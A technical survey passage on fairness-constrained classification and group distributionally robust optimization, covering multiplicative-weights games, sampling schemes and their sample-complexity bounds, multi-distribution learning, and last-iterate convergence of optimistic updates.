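*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) instead used the game to find the most accurate classifier that satisfies given fairness constraints. One such constraint, demographic parity, requires positive predictions to be equally common in every group. Another, equalized odds, requires this separately among people whose true label is positive and among those whose true label is negative.

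Each constraint k gets a multiplier λ_k, which works as a price for violating it. With s_k for η_q times the accumulated violation of constraint k, the multiplicative update sets

λ_k = B exp(s_k) / (1 + sum over j of exp(s_j)).

The limit B caps the sum of the multipliers. The extra 1 in the denominator lets them all shrink towards zero when the classifier satisfies every constraint, whereas group weights can't because they must sum to 1. The learner then retrains on the data with a separate penalty for each kind of mistake on each example. Any classification method that accepts such penalties works, and the output is again a randomized classifier.

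The guarantee is therefore much weaker than in the minimax game. For demographic parity with two groups, B = 10 and a target accuracy of 0.05, the theorem allows up to about a million rounds, and the classifier may still exceed the permitted disparity by 0.11 before accounting for sampling error. A larger B tightens the constraints but requires more rounds. The algorithm can stop much earlier than the theorem's limit because it computes the gap between the two players' guarantees in each round.

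Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with three existing ones on income, recidivism, bar exam and occupation data, holding out a quarter of each dataset for testing. The existing methods reweighted examples, changed training labels or adjusted a finished classifier's outputs. The new method matched or beat all three, within statistical uncertainty. Most methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch occupation data, where the relative increase in error was largest.

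### Minimax group fairness

The regulator game of Diana and colleagues is the retraining version of group DRO. After T rounds, the algorithm returns a randomized model that gives each of the T models equal probability. Their theorem is the source of the ln m / (2ε²) round count for an error of ε. (The step size printed in the proof, 8 ln m / T, lacks a square root. With that value, the Hedge bound would never fall below 1/8 per round.)

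The figure of 277 rounds also assumes equal starting weights, but their algorithm starts each group's weight at its share of the data. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the data, the more general bound gives about 920 rounds.

A second algorithm trades worst-group error against overall error. It looks for the lowest overall error such that no group's error exceeds a chosen cap c. Each group has a multiplier λ_i that starts at 0, and each round has two steps:

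1. The learner minimizes the sum over groups of (p_i + λ_i) L_i(θ), where p_i is again the group's share of the data.
2. The regulator adds η_q (L_i(θ) − c) to each λ_i and replaces any negative result with 0.

With a loose cap, the multipliers stay at zero and the result is ERM. Running the algorithm for many values of c traces the whole trade-off. The regulator's update here is additive, and the proof must allow multipliers as large as 1/ε, so the guarantee is far weaker. It requires 16.6 million rounds for 4 groups and an error of 0.05.

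Diana and colleagues tested the algorithms on six datasets:

| Dataset | Examples | Groups | Quantity to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 | race | violent crime rate |
| Bike | 8,760 | season | hourly bicycle rentals in Seoul |
| COMPAS | 4,904 | race and sex | recidivism within two years |
| Marketing | 45,211 | job | whether a bank customer takes a term deposit |
| Student | 395 | sex | final grade |
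| Internet Traffic | 50,790 | protocol | whether a connection is an attack |

Linear regression matches the theory exactly because a computer can solve the weighted problem optimally. On the crime data, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.005 for communities with a white plurality and a reported 0.3 for those with a black plurality. Minimax training reduced the highest group error to just under 0.02. Three groups ended with nearly equal errors, and white-plurality communities stayed slightly below them.

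Two comparisons tested minimax training against the equal-error version of Agarwal and colleagues' method. On the bicycle data, requiring equal errors raised the autumn and winter errors to the minimax value and helped no other season. On COMPAS, the equal-error model had errors of 0.38 to 0.39 in every group, while minimax training gave group errors between 0.295 and about 0.325. Both methods used the same type of underlying classifier, so that choice doesn't explain the gap. Part of the difficulty is that equality constraints, unlike minimax training, can require negative example weights, which make the squared error non-convex.

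Slightly relaxing a cap on group false positive rates can lower overall error considerably. With no cap, the highest false positive rate of any COMPAS group was about 0.37. Eliminating false positives entirely, which a model can do by never predicting recidivism, led to an overall error of 0.44. Raising the cap from 0 to 0.05 lowered the overall error to 0.39.

The COMPAS and crime results are for the training data, so they show how well the algorithm optimizes, not how well it would do on new people. On two larger datasets, Diana and colleagues held out a quarter of the examples. Between the training and held-out examples, the errors on the bicycle data barely changed, and the highest error on the internet traffic data rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0029. The gap can be much larger for small groups. Awasthi and colleagues constructed a regression problem with 20 inputs in which one group has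 fewer than 20 labelled examples. Many models fit those examples perfectly and still do very badly on the group as a whole, so a low worst-group training loss is weak evidence that a model works well for every group.

Classification adds another gap between theory and practice. No efficient method minimizes the number of mistakes directly, so the experiments used a convex substitute such as the logistic loss. The theorem applies to that substitute, not to the error rate. On the marketing data, the trade-off curves for the two had similar shapes, which is encouraging but may not hold on other data.

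### Work from 2025 and 2026

Much recent work keeps the minimax game but changes the learner or the setting. *M²FGB* (2025) applies the minimax objective to gradient-boosted decision trees. *FedPF* (2025) applies the game to federated learning and proves that the averages approach a saddle point at rate 1/√T, given a convex surrogate loss and bounded multipliers. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the constraint method of Agarwal and colleagues from two classes to many and gives a convergence theorem that allows for imperfect retraining.

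The method is also used in statistics. *Approximate minimax regret for conditionally similar tests* (2026) treats the alternative hypotheses that a significance test should detect as the groups. The best response is the most powerful test for the current mixture of alternatives, and the update moves weight to the alternatives where the test falls furthest short of what was achievable.

*Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) used the fairness problem of Diana and colleagues to benchmark solvers that don't rely on averaging. The losses were exponential and therefore unbounded, and of the existing solvers, only aGRAAL avoided numerical overflow. Many guarantees assume bounded losses or slopes, and overflow can occur when that assumption fails.

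The number of groups is a harder limitation. The round count grows only with ln m, but the algorithm still has to store and update m weights, which is impossible if the groups are, say, all the subsets of patients that a small decision tree can describe. Okoroafor studies this case with the more demanding goal of doing nearly as well on every group as the best model for that group, with each shortfall weighted by the group's probability. Instead of using Hedge, one player adds random noise to the past payoffs and calls a routine that searches jointly for the group and rival model that reveal the current predictor's largest weighted shortfall. This joint search generally requires more than ordinary training, because under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, separate routines for groups and for models can't in general be combined efficiently into a joint one. Ordinary model training is enough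 when each input belongs to a limited number of groups and these can be listed. The data requirement is of order (d_G + d_H)/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the collections of groups and models, a measure of their complexity. For a broad range of such collections, no algorithm can succeed with substantially less data, even with unlimited computing power. The output is still a randomized average over rounds, but if the inputs have a computable ordering, a rounding step makes it deterministic with a data requirement of the same order.

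## How much data does the scheme need when group losses are sampled?

The round counts in the last section assume that both players have exact group losses. Computing those takes a pass through all the data in every round, so practical algorithms draw a few examples and use their losses instead. The loss of a random example from group i equals L_i(θ) on average, but a single draw can be far from that average. We now count the number of examples drawn instead of the number of rounds.

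The meaning of this count depends on where the examples come from. If every draw is new data, the bounds below apply to the population loss. Most training runs instead draw repeatedly from a fixed training set, in which case the bounds apply only to the training loss and the count measures computation.

### Three ways to draw the examples

Sagawa and colleagues use uniform sampling. Each round has three steps:

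1. Pick a group i, with equal probability for all m groups, and draw a random example from it. Call its loss ℓ.
2. Multiply q_i by exp(η_q ℓ), then rescale the weights.
3. Take a gradient step on ℓ with step size η_θ q_i.

For the same number of passes over the data, the running time is within 5% of ordinary training. Let the error be the amount by which the average model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable value. For convex losses, the expected error is at most

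2m √(10(B²G² + M² ln m) / T),

where B limits the length of θ and, as before, G limits the length of the gradient and M the size of the loss.

Zhang and colleagues also analyze a scheme that draws one example from every group in each round. The weight player then receives noisy estimates of all m group losses and can run ordinary Hedge. The error after T rounds is of order √(log m / T), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of log m/ε² rounds, or m log m/ε² examples.

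The scheme can also sample the group from q itself, as in the GDRO-EXP3 algorithm of Soma and colleagues. Each round then needs one example, which both players use. The model takes an ordinary unweighted gradient step on it, because groups with large weights already come up more often. The weight player multiplies q_i by exp(η_q ℓ/q_i) and rescales q. This update is from EXP3, an algorithm for bandit problems, in which a gambler picks one slot machine per round and sees only that machine's payoff. The bound on the total is again of order m log m/ε² examples.

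### Dividing by the sampling probability

The division by q_i corrects for how often each group comes up. Suppose that an algorithm draws group i with probability r_i. It estimates the drawn group's loss as ℓ/r_i and every other group's loss as 0. Group j comes up with probability r_j, so the average of its estimate is

r_j × L_j(θ)/r_j + (1 − r_j) × 0 = L_j(θ).

The estimate is therefore unbiased. In the earlier example with losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, if all examples in a group have the same loss, uniform sampling gives group 3 an estimate of 2.4 in a third of the rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.8. Under uniform sampling the correction is the same factor, m, for every group, so Sagawa and colleagues can leave it out and include it in the step sizes instead.

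This correction produces the m in front of the bound. Hedge's regret bound grows in proportion to the range of the losses, and estimates of losses between 0 and 1 range from 0 to m. Likewise, the model's corrected gradient, m q_i times the gradient of ℓ, can have length up to mG. Both regret bounds therefore grow by a factor of m. Since the error shrinks like 1/√T, reaching the same error takes m² times as many rounds. Drawing one example from every group uses only m times as many examples per round, so the bound for uniform sampling, of order m² log m/ε², is worse by a factor of m.

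Soma and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to uniform sampling itself, but much of it comes from the proof. A finer version of the Hedge argument replaces the squared range with the average of q_1 L̂_1² + … + q_m L̂_m², where L̂_i is the estimate for group i. Only the drawn group contributes, so for losses up to 1 this average is at most

q_1/r_1 + q_2/r_2 + … + q_m/r_m.

If the group is sampled from q, every term is 1 and the sum is m. If it is sampled uniformly, the terms are m q_i and the sum is again m. Under uniform sampling, the square can reach m² in a single round, but its average is no larger than under EXP3. With a suitably small η_q, the weight player therefore still needs only order m log m/ε² examples. This is consistent with *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration* (Carmon and Hausler, 2022), which, according to Zhang and colleagues,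 reached the same order in expectation by clipping the uniform-sampling estimates.

With uniform sampling, the model's corrected gradient has an average squared length of up to mG², compared with G² when the group is drawn from q. If D is again the diameter of the set of models, uniform sampling needs on the order of m(G²D² + M² log m)/ε² examples, compared with (G²D² + M² m log m)/ε² for sampling from q. Sampling from q helps most when GD is large.

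### The bounds in numbers

Take an error of 0.1, G = M = 1, and models in a ball of radius 1, so that D = 2. The published bounds then allow the following numbers of examples:

| Scheme | Source of the bound | 4 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Sagawa and colleagues | 153,000 | 224 million |
| Uniform sampling | Soma and colleagues | 21,700 | 26 million |
| One example per group | Zhang and colleagues | 30,200 | 2.0 million |
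| Sampling from q (EXP3) | Soma and colleagues | 3,000 | 185,000 |
| Sampling from q (Exp3-IX) | Zhang and colleagues | 33,000 | 712,000 |

These are worst-case upper bounds, not predictions. The first two rows describe the same algorithm, so the difference between them shows how heavily the constants depend on the proof. With 4 groups, the choice of proof matters about as much as the choice of scheme, but with 100 groups, sampling from q has a clear advantage. The proof behind the two rows from Soma and colleagues also has a gap, which using Exp3-IX fixes but makes the constants larger.

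### A limit for every algorithm

Soma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee an error of ε with fewer than order (G²D² + M²m)/ε² examples. The part that grows with m comes from a simple construction. Let θ be a number between 0 and 1, and let δ be a small positive number. Each example's loss is a coin flip worth 0 or 1, plus δ(1 − θ) for groups 1 to m − 1 or δθ for group m.

If all the coins are fair, the best choice is θ = 1/2. If one of the first m − 1 coins comes up 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, the best choice is θ = 1. Any θ has an error of at least δ/4 in one of these two cases, so an algorithm must tell them apart to guarantee a smaller error. Detecting a bias of δ takes order 1/δ² flips. The biased coin could be any of the m − 1, so the algorithm must flip each of them that often, which takes order m/δ² examples in total.

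This leaves a factor of log m between the lower bound and the bound for EXP3. The Tsallis-entropy version of the algorithm was meant to remove that factor. Its bound in the original paper is at most 4,000 examples for 4 groups and 81,000 for 100, and it is lower than the EXP3 bound for 8 or more groups.

Soma and colleagues also tested the algorithms on census data, training linear classifiers to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They used six groups defined by race and gender, and tuned each algorithm's step sizes. Both their algorithms converged faster than uniform sampling. On synthetic data with 10, 50 and 100 groups, their advantage grew with the number of groups. The Tsallis version came within 0.0001 of the optimum on the census data after a million rounds of 10 examples each. Even with G, D and M all set to 1, its bound guarantees that accuracy only after 5 billion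 rounds.

### A gap in the proofs

The two-regret argument compares the weight player with the group that turns out to be worst over the whole run. Which group that is depends on the models, and therefore on the random draws, so an estimate that is unbiased for every group fixed in advance can still be biased for this one. If a few draws make a group's loss look lower than it is, the weight player gives that group too little weight, the model gets worse on it, and it becomes more likely to end up as the worst group. The worst group's loss estimates therefore tend to be too low.

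Zhang and colleagues point out that Soma and colleagues' original analysis misses this dependence. It covers only comparisons fixed in advance, which isn't enough to bound the worst-group loss.

Zhang and colleagues find a related flaw in *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022). Its algorithm draws one example from each of the m groups and reuses these examples for m rounds of weight updates, while the model gets one new example per round, so the total is about two examples per round. But from the third round on, the model depends on the reused examples through the weights, so the losses on those examples are biased estimates of the group losses, much as training loss is a biased estimate of test loss. According to Zhang and colleagues, Haghtalab and colleagues switched to a bandit algorithm in 2023 after hearing of the problem.

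EXP3 is also erratic. With 4 groups and 3,000 rounds, the recommended η_q is about 0.015. If a group with weight 0.001 is sampled and its example has a loss of 0.5, the group's estimated loss is 0.5/0.001 = 500, and its weight jumps to 0.67 in one round. Soma and colleagues note that plain EXP3 often has high regret in individual runs even though its average regret is low, and they used a more stable variant, EXP3P, in their experiments.

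Zhang and colleagues' repair uses Exp3-IX, where IX stands for "implicit exploration". For losses between 0 and 1, the weight player estimates how far the drawn group's loss falls short of 1, as

(1 − ℓ) / (q_i + γ), with γ = η_q/2,

and multiplies q_i by exp(−η_q × this estimate). The γ in the denominator makes the estimate slightly too small on average but keeps it from exploding. The exponent never goes below −2, so a single draw can't shrink a weight by more than a factor of about 7.4 before rescaling. No draw directly raises the drawn group's weight either. A neglected group with a high loss gains weight gradually, as draws of other groups shrink theirs.

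With less variable estimates, the regret bound holds with high probability, not just on average, so it covers whichever group turns out to be worst. The scheme still needs on the order of m log m/ε² examples. Zhang and colleagues also give versions of their algorithms that don't need T in advance and can stop at any round, but their error bound is larger by a factor of order log T.

Soma and colleagues in effect accepted the criticism in the version they published in January 2025, *Near-Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, whose title formerly began with "Optimal". They replaced EXP3 with EXP3P in the theorem and now describe their bounds as tight up to a log factor. The theorem still states the old constants, but its new proof establishes only the order of magnitude, so the figures of 3,000 and 185,000 lack a complete proof.

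The guarantee for the Tsallis version is now much weaker, because it compares models only under the fixed weights of a saddle point. In the first two-group example, where the saddle point is θ = 0 with equal weights, a model with θ = 0.1 has an error of only 0.005 under those weights, but its worst-group loss is 0.605, which is 0.105 above the optimum. Zhang and colleagues cite a conjecture that no bandit algorithm can remove the logarithm when the opponent reacts to the algorithm's choices, as the model does here.

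### When some groups have less data

Everything so far assumes that the algorithm can draw unlimited examples from any group. Suppose instead that group i has only n_i examples, with the groups ordered so that n_1 is the largest and n_m the smallest. A simple approach is to draw one example from every group in each of n_m rounds. This gives an error of order √(log m / n_m) and leaves most of the larger groups' data unused.

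Zhang and colleagues propose two alternatives. The first runs for n_1 rounds and includes group i in each round with probability n_i/n_1. Dividing by this probability would make the estimates unbiased but noisy enough to make the bound worse than the simple approach's. The algorithm therefore skips the division, which amounts to multiplying group i's loss by n_i/n_1 in the objective.

The second alternative draws larger batches from larger groups, so that their losses are less noisy. It uses mirror-prox, a method that takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then takes the real step from the original point with that gradient. This requires smooth losses, and it again rescales each group's loss in the objective. For three groups, the error bounds are roughly as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

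| Method | 1,000,000 examples | 100,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal draws | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Random inclusion | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Larger batches | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | 0.0101 |

The rows measure error against different targets, so they don't show that larger batches are best. Because of the rescaling, the smallest group's target loss can be 100 times the largest group's under random inclusion, and about 9 times under the batch method. This hardly matters if one model can do well on every group, since all the targets are then close to zero. But if the groups conflict, both methods favour the large groups, which defeats the purpose of group DRO.

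With a fixed training set, an algorithm can also save computation by revisiting the data. *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024) does this with variance reduction, which generally means computing exact values occasionally and using samples only to estimate the changes since then. For N convex losses, Carmon and Hausler's method needs about N/ε^(2/3) + 1/ε² evaluations to reach an error of ε, up to logarithmic factors. For a large N and an error of 0.01, that is about 22 passes over the losses.

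### Multi-distribution learning

The results above assume convex losses. Multi-distribution learning addresses the same question for classifiers, usually with their error rate as the loss. The learner may randomize among the classifiers in a class H, so the game does not require any convexity in the classifiers themselves.

Blum, Haghtalab, Procaccia and Qiao started this line of work in 2017 with the case where one classifier is perfect on every group. As Haghtalab and colleagues recount, with m groups, an algorithm that chooses which group to sample as it goes needs about log m times as much data as a single group would. Drawing a batch from every group in advance takes about m times as much.

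Haghtalab and colleagues extended the idea to the general case, where no classifier is perfect. For a finite class H and a failure probability of δ, their bound is of order

(log |H| + m log(m/δ)) / ε².

The number of groups adds to the amount of data needed instead of multiplying it. With 2^1000 classifiers, 100 groups and δ = 0.05, the numerator is about 1,450. It would be about 690 for one group learned alone, and at least 69,000 for 100 groups learned separately. The scheme needs less data than separate learning because the learner can evaluate every classifier in H on each example drawn from the current mixture of groups. Only the weight player needs examples from each group, which it uses to compare the groups.

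Most useful classes are infinite, and the bounds then depend on the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes*, posed as an open problem whether order (d + m)/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithms. Two known approaches fell short:

- The learner can first reduce the class to a finite one that behaves almost identically on every group, which adds a term of order dm/ε.
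- It can retrain fully on new data in each round, as in the last section. That takes order log m/ε² rounds with d/ε² examples each, or d log m/ε⁴ in total.

Again ignoring constants and logarithms, the better of these bounds is about 1.1 million examples when d = 1,000, m = 100 and the error is 0.1. The hoped-for figure is 110,000, and learning each group separately takes 10 million.

The usual proof technique, the two-regret argument, was part of the difficulty because it bounds each player's regret separately, against any opponent. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao show that an arbitrary sequence of groups can force the learner to use order dm/ε² examples, as many as for learning the groups separately. A better bound therefore has to rely on the opponent following a particular rule.

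Two papers solved the problem in December 2023. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) shows that order (d + m)/ε² samples suffice, up to logarithmic factors. *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) reaches the same order, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of m/ε. Learning many groups therefore needs little more data than learning one, as long as m is no larger than d.

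This saving requires control over data collection. As Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao point out, a dataset already collected in equal shares still needs order dm/ε² examples. An organization that can collect more data from its weakest groups therefore has a much better option than one that can only reweight its existing data. Changing the collection plan after every example is rarely practical, so *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) studies how the total amount of data needed depends on the number of rounds in which the algorithm may draw it.

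### Easier and harder cases

Since these bounds cover the worst case, researchers have recently studied which conditions reduce the number of samples needed. One candidate is limited label noise, which for a single group lowers the dependence on the error from 1/ε² to 1/ε. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet, 2026) proves that this advantage mostly disappears with several groups, even if the learner may return a different classifier for each one. The learner still needs on the order of m/ε² samples unless it treats every group separately. The obstacle is the number of samples needed to certify that a classifier is close to the best one for a group.

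Separate learning can therefore be the better choice when the noise is limited. It takes roughly dm/ε examples, which is fewer than m/ε² when the VC dimension d is below 1/ε, or about 100 at an error ε of 0.01.

The scheme can need less data when only a few groups are candidates for the worst loss. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, by Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, calls a problem (λ, β)-sparse if, for every model θ, there is a set of at most β groups whose losses all exceed those of the other groups by at least λ. An algorithm can then concentrate its sampling on those groups, and the main term in the number of samples can depend on β instead of m. If the set contains at most 5 of 100 languages at each θ, the algorithm could need far fewer samples. However, the condition has to hold for every θ, including those where many groups are nearly tied. In the first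 two-group example, the losses are equal at θ = 0, so β can't be 1 and the bound offers no improvement.

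## Do the model and the weights settle, or only their averages?

The bounds so far cover the average of the models from all T rounds, or one model drawn at random. In practice, people usually deploy the last model, which these bounds don't cover. An average can settle while the individual models keep moving, just as a pendulum's average position stays steady while it swings.

### The two-group example near its saddle point

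The losses L_1 = (θ − 1)²/2 and L_2 = (θ + 1)²/2 have their saddle point at θ = 0 and q = 1/2, where q is the weight of group 1. Let a = η_θ, b = η_q and s = ½ ln(q/(1 − q)), so that s = 0 at the saddle point. The multiplicative update adds b(L_1 − L_2)/2 to s, which equals −bθ because L_1 − L_2 = −2θ.

The slope of the weighted loss is θ − (2q − 1), and 2q − 1 equals tanh(s), which is close to s when s is small. If both players update at once, a round near the saddle point is therefore

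θ_new = (1 − a)θ + a s

s_new = s − bθ.

The determinant of this linear map, the factor by which it scales areas, is (1 − a) + ab, and its trace is 2 − a. The iterates converge exactly when the determinant is below 1 and the absolute value of the trace is less than 1 plus the determinant. When a is below 2, the trace condition always holds, so the iterates converge exactly when b is below 1.

If the losses are instead −θ and θ, the worst-group loss is |θ|, the saddle point is the same, and s still changes by −bθ. But the slope of the weighted loss is now −(2q − 1), so θ_new = θ + a s. The determinant becomes 1 + ab, so the iterates spiral outward for every choice of step sizes.

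Adding cθ²/2 to both linear losses connects the two cases, with c = 1 giving the quadratic example up to a constant. The determinant becomes 1 − ac + ab, and for ac below 2 the iterates converge exactly when b is below the curvature c. Curvature pulls θ back towards the solution in every round. The term ab counteracts this pull, because each player responds to the other's position in the previous round.

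### Updating in turns

Training code often updates q first and then uses the new q in the model's step, as the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues does. Putting s_new into the equation for θ gives

θ_new = (1 − a − ab)θ + a s.

The term ab now cancels, leaving a determinant of 1 − a for the quadratic losses and 1 for the linear ones. With a = 0.1, the quadratic case converges for any b below 4/a − 2 = 38, compared with a limit of 1 before. In the linear case, the iterates circle the saddle point as long as ab is below 4.

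The table lists the largest |θ| each time θ swings to the other side. The values come from the exact updates, not linearized ones, starting at θ = 0.2 and q = 1/2 with a = b = 0.5.

| Losses | Updates | Start | First swing | Second swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | At once | 0.200 | 0.112 | 0.047 |
| Quadratic | In turns | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.008 |
| Linear | At once | 0.200 | 0.428 | 0.867 |
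| Linear | In turns | 0.200 | 0.205 | 0.207 |

The values in the last row vary slightly because the rounds don't fall exactly on the peaks. Taking turns stops the growth but doesn't provide the damping that curvature would.

*Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) notes that most analyses assume simultaneous updates because they are simpler, although alternating updates are more natural in practical training. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that alternating gradient steps converge much faster than simultaneous ones near the solution when the objective curves in both players' variables. Group DRO doesn't meet that condition, since its objective is linear in q, but the example shows a similar benefit.

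Taking turns also improves the bound for the average model. The weight player now chooses each round's weights after seeing that round's losses. As shown earlier, the new weights maximize η_q q · L − KL(q ‖ q_old), and the maximum is ln Z, so η_q q_new · L is at least ln Z in every round. Adding up the rounds as in the Hedge proof gives a regret of at most ln m / η_q, without the term η_q T/8 that grew with the step size. This argument needs exact losses. If the same random example is used for both updates, the new weights depend on that example, which biases the model's gradient.

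### How an average can settle without its parts

Suppose that θ must lie between −1 and 1 and that both players use the step sizes recommended earlier for T = 10,000. For the linear losses these are a = 0.02 and b ≈ 0.012. Starting from θ = 0.2 and q = 1/2, with simultaneous updates, the iterates go round the saddle point about 24 times, and by the end θ swings between roughly −0.6 and 0.6. Yet the average of θ is within 0.005 of zero. Since s changes by −bθ in each round, the average must equal

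(s at the start − s at the end) / (bT),

and the numerator stays small while the denominator grows.

With curvature, the last iterate can be more accurate than the average. Suppose the quadratic example starts from the ERM solution, θ = 0.8 and q = 0.9, with the recommended a = 0.01 and b ≈ 0.012. After 10,000 rounds, the last θ is zero to more than ten decimal places, but the average is still about 0.009 because it includes the early rounds. Averaging corrects for cycling but reduces accuracy when there is none.

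### Multiplicative weights move away from the solution

The linear example resembles a matrix game, in which both players choose probability vectors and the payoff is linear in each. Group DRO takes this form when the learner mixes models from a fixed list. Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, studied games with an interior saddle point, one that gives every option a positive probability. When both players run the multiplicative update, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the saddle point to the current pair never decreases, and the pair moves towards the boundary, where some probabilities are zero. This happens even if the players use different or decreasing step sizes.

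The outward movement is consistent with the regret bounds. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* tracks each player's accumulated payoffs and shows that, after a change of coordinates, they rotate around the saddle point. Each rotation increases their distance from it by a constant and takes time proportional to that distance. The number of rotations therefore grows only like the square root of the number of rounds, which is slow enough for the regret per round to go to zero.

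Randomness makes the last iterate worse. In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021), each player draws one option at random per round and updates on the payoffs against the opponent's draw. Even players that start exactly at an interior saddle point move away from it, though they would stay there without the randomness. With fixed step sizes, the players eventually spend almost all their time near pure strategies, where each puts nearly all its probability on one option. For a weight player, this means putting nearly all the training weight on one group at a time.

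### Optimistic updates

A small change to the update reverses the spiral. Both players treat the latest change in their feedback as a forecast of the next one:

q_i ← q_i exp(η_q (2L_i(θ_t) − L_i(θ_{t−1}))) / Z.

The model likewise steps along 2g_t − g_{t−1}, where g_t is its gradient in round t. This pairs the optimistic multiplicative-weights update with an optimistic gradient step. It adds almost no overhead, since each player only has to store the previous round's feedback.

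In the linear example, simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the saddle point by √(1 + ab) per round (with suitably scaled axes). For ab up to 1/4, the optimistic version eventually multiplies it by

√((1 + √(1 − 4ab)) / 2),

which is below 1. With a = b = 0.1, a tiny displacement grows about 145-fold over 1,000 ordinary rounds, while the optimistic factor shrinks it to about 0.6% of its size. With step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the total effect over T rounds is only a constant factor, so optimism needs step sizes that don't shrink with T.

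Daskalakis and Panageas proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* (2018) that the last iterate converges in matrix games with a unique solution if the step size is small enough. Their analysis needed an exponentially small step size, as Wei, Lee and colleagues observe in *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020). For payoffs between −1 and 1, Wei, Lee and colleagues allow any step size up to 1/8 and bound the divergence from the solution by C_3(1 + C_4)^(−t), where both constants depend on the game. In their experiments on a random 32-by-32 game, an additive version with projection (optimistic gradient descent-ascent) converged faster than the multiplicative one.

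Requiring a unique solution is restrictive, because several mixtures of models may be equally good. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) instead requires that at least one solution give every option positive probability. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) drops the uniqueness requirement completely. It also allows curved objectives that are convex-concave and whose gradients change at a rate of at most L, with convergence for step sizes below 1/(3L). The key lemma, proved with help from ChatGPT 5.5, handles weights that approach zero.

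Orabona's theorem gives no convergence rate, and it requires both players to choose probability vectors. It therefore applies to a learner that mixes models from a fixed list, but not directly to one that takes gradient steps on θ. In 1980, Popov had proved the corresponding result for additive steps by both players.

### Why an algorithm may need to forget

Convergence can be extremely slow. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, prove this with a game that has only two options per player. With the players' roles swapped, it becomes a group DRO problem with two models and two groups, where δ is a small positive number:

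| | Loss on group 1 | Loss on group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1/2 − δ | 1 |
| Model B | 1/2 | 0 |

The best mixture uses the two models almost equally, with slightly more of B, and has a worst-group loss just under 1/2. Both players start with equal probabilities and run the optimistic multiplicative update:

1. Model B does much better at equal group weights, so the learner moves towards it. Group 2's loss falls, and nearly all the weight goes to group 1.
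2. On group 1, model A is better by only δ, so the learner drifts back towards A very slowly, over a number of rounds of order 1/δ. Group 1 has the higher loss all this time and builds up a large lead in accumulated loss.
3. Once A's share passes about one half, group 2 becomes the worst group. But group 1's lead takes another 1/δ rounds or so to wear off. Until then the learner keeps moving towards A, and group 2's loss keeps rising.

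Cai and colleagues show that after on the order of 1/δ rounds, the worst-group loss can still exceed the optimum by a constant that doesn't depend on δ. Because δ can be arbitrarily small, no bound on the last iterate's error can depend only on the number of models, groups and rounds. They conjecture that decreasing the step sizes wouldn't help, since the players would take longer to reverse direction.

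*When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) traces the slow convergence to the edge of the simplex, where each round reduces the divergence from the solution by a vanishingly small amount. If the smallest probability at a unique interior solution is p, the time to converge can grow like exp(1/p). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 for p = 0.1 and nearly 500 million for p = 0.05. Convergence can therefore be very slow when a group needs a small but positive weight.

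The additive method can lose information about past losses, because once a group's weight reaches 1, the projection discards any further increase. In matrix games, the last iterate of optimistic gradient descent-ascent has an error of order 1/√T after T steps, with a factor that depends on the size of the game but not on a quantity like δ.

The multiplicative update can also discount old losses exponentially if we raise each old weight to the power 1 − λ, for a small positive λ, before applying the new factor. In the linear example with simultaneous updates, s_new becomes (1 − λ)s − bθ and the determinant becomes 1 − λ + ab, so the iterates converge once λ exceeds ab. However, the discount pulls the weights towards equality and in general moves the saddle point. The softmax rule from earlier is the extreme case, since it uses no past losses, and it stops the cycling in this example for ab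 below 2.

### What sampling noise takes away

Optimism also improves averages. Rakhlin and Sridharan showed in 2013 that if both players in a matrix game use optimistic updates, the error of the averages falls like 1/T instead of 1/√T. The weight player's regret is at most about

ln m / η_q + η_q × (the sum over rounds of the squared change in the losses).

If the model moves slowly, successive losses are nearly equal and the sum stays small, which allows a constant step size.

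Soma and colleagues point out that this result doesn't apply to group DRO with sampled losses. If a loss estimate has variance σ², two independent estimates differ by 2σ² in mean square even when the model hasn't moved. The sum of these squared differences grows in proportion to T, and the best step size again gives a regret of order √T.

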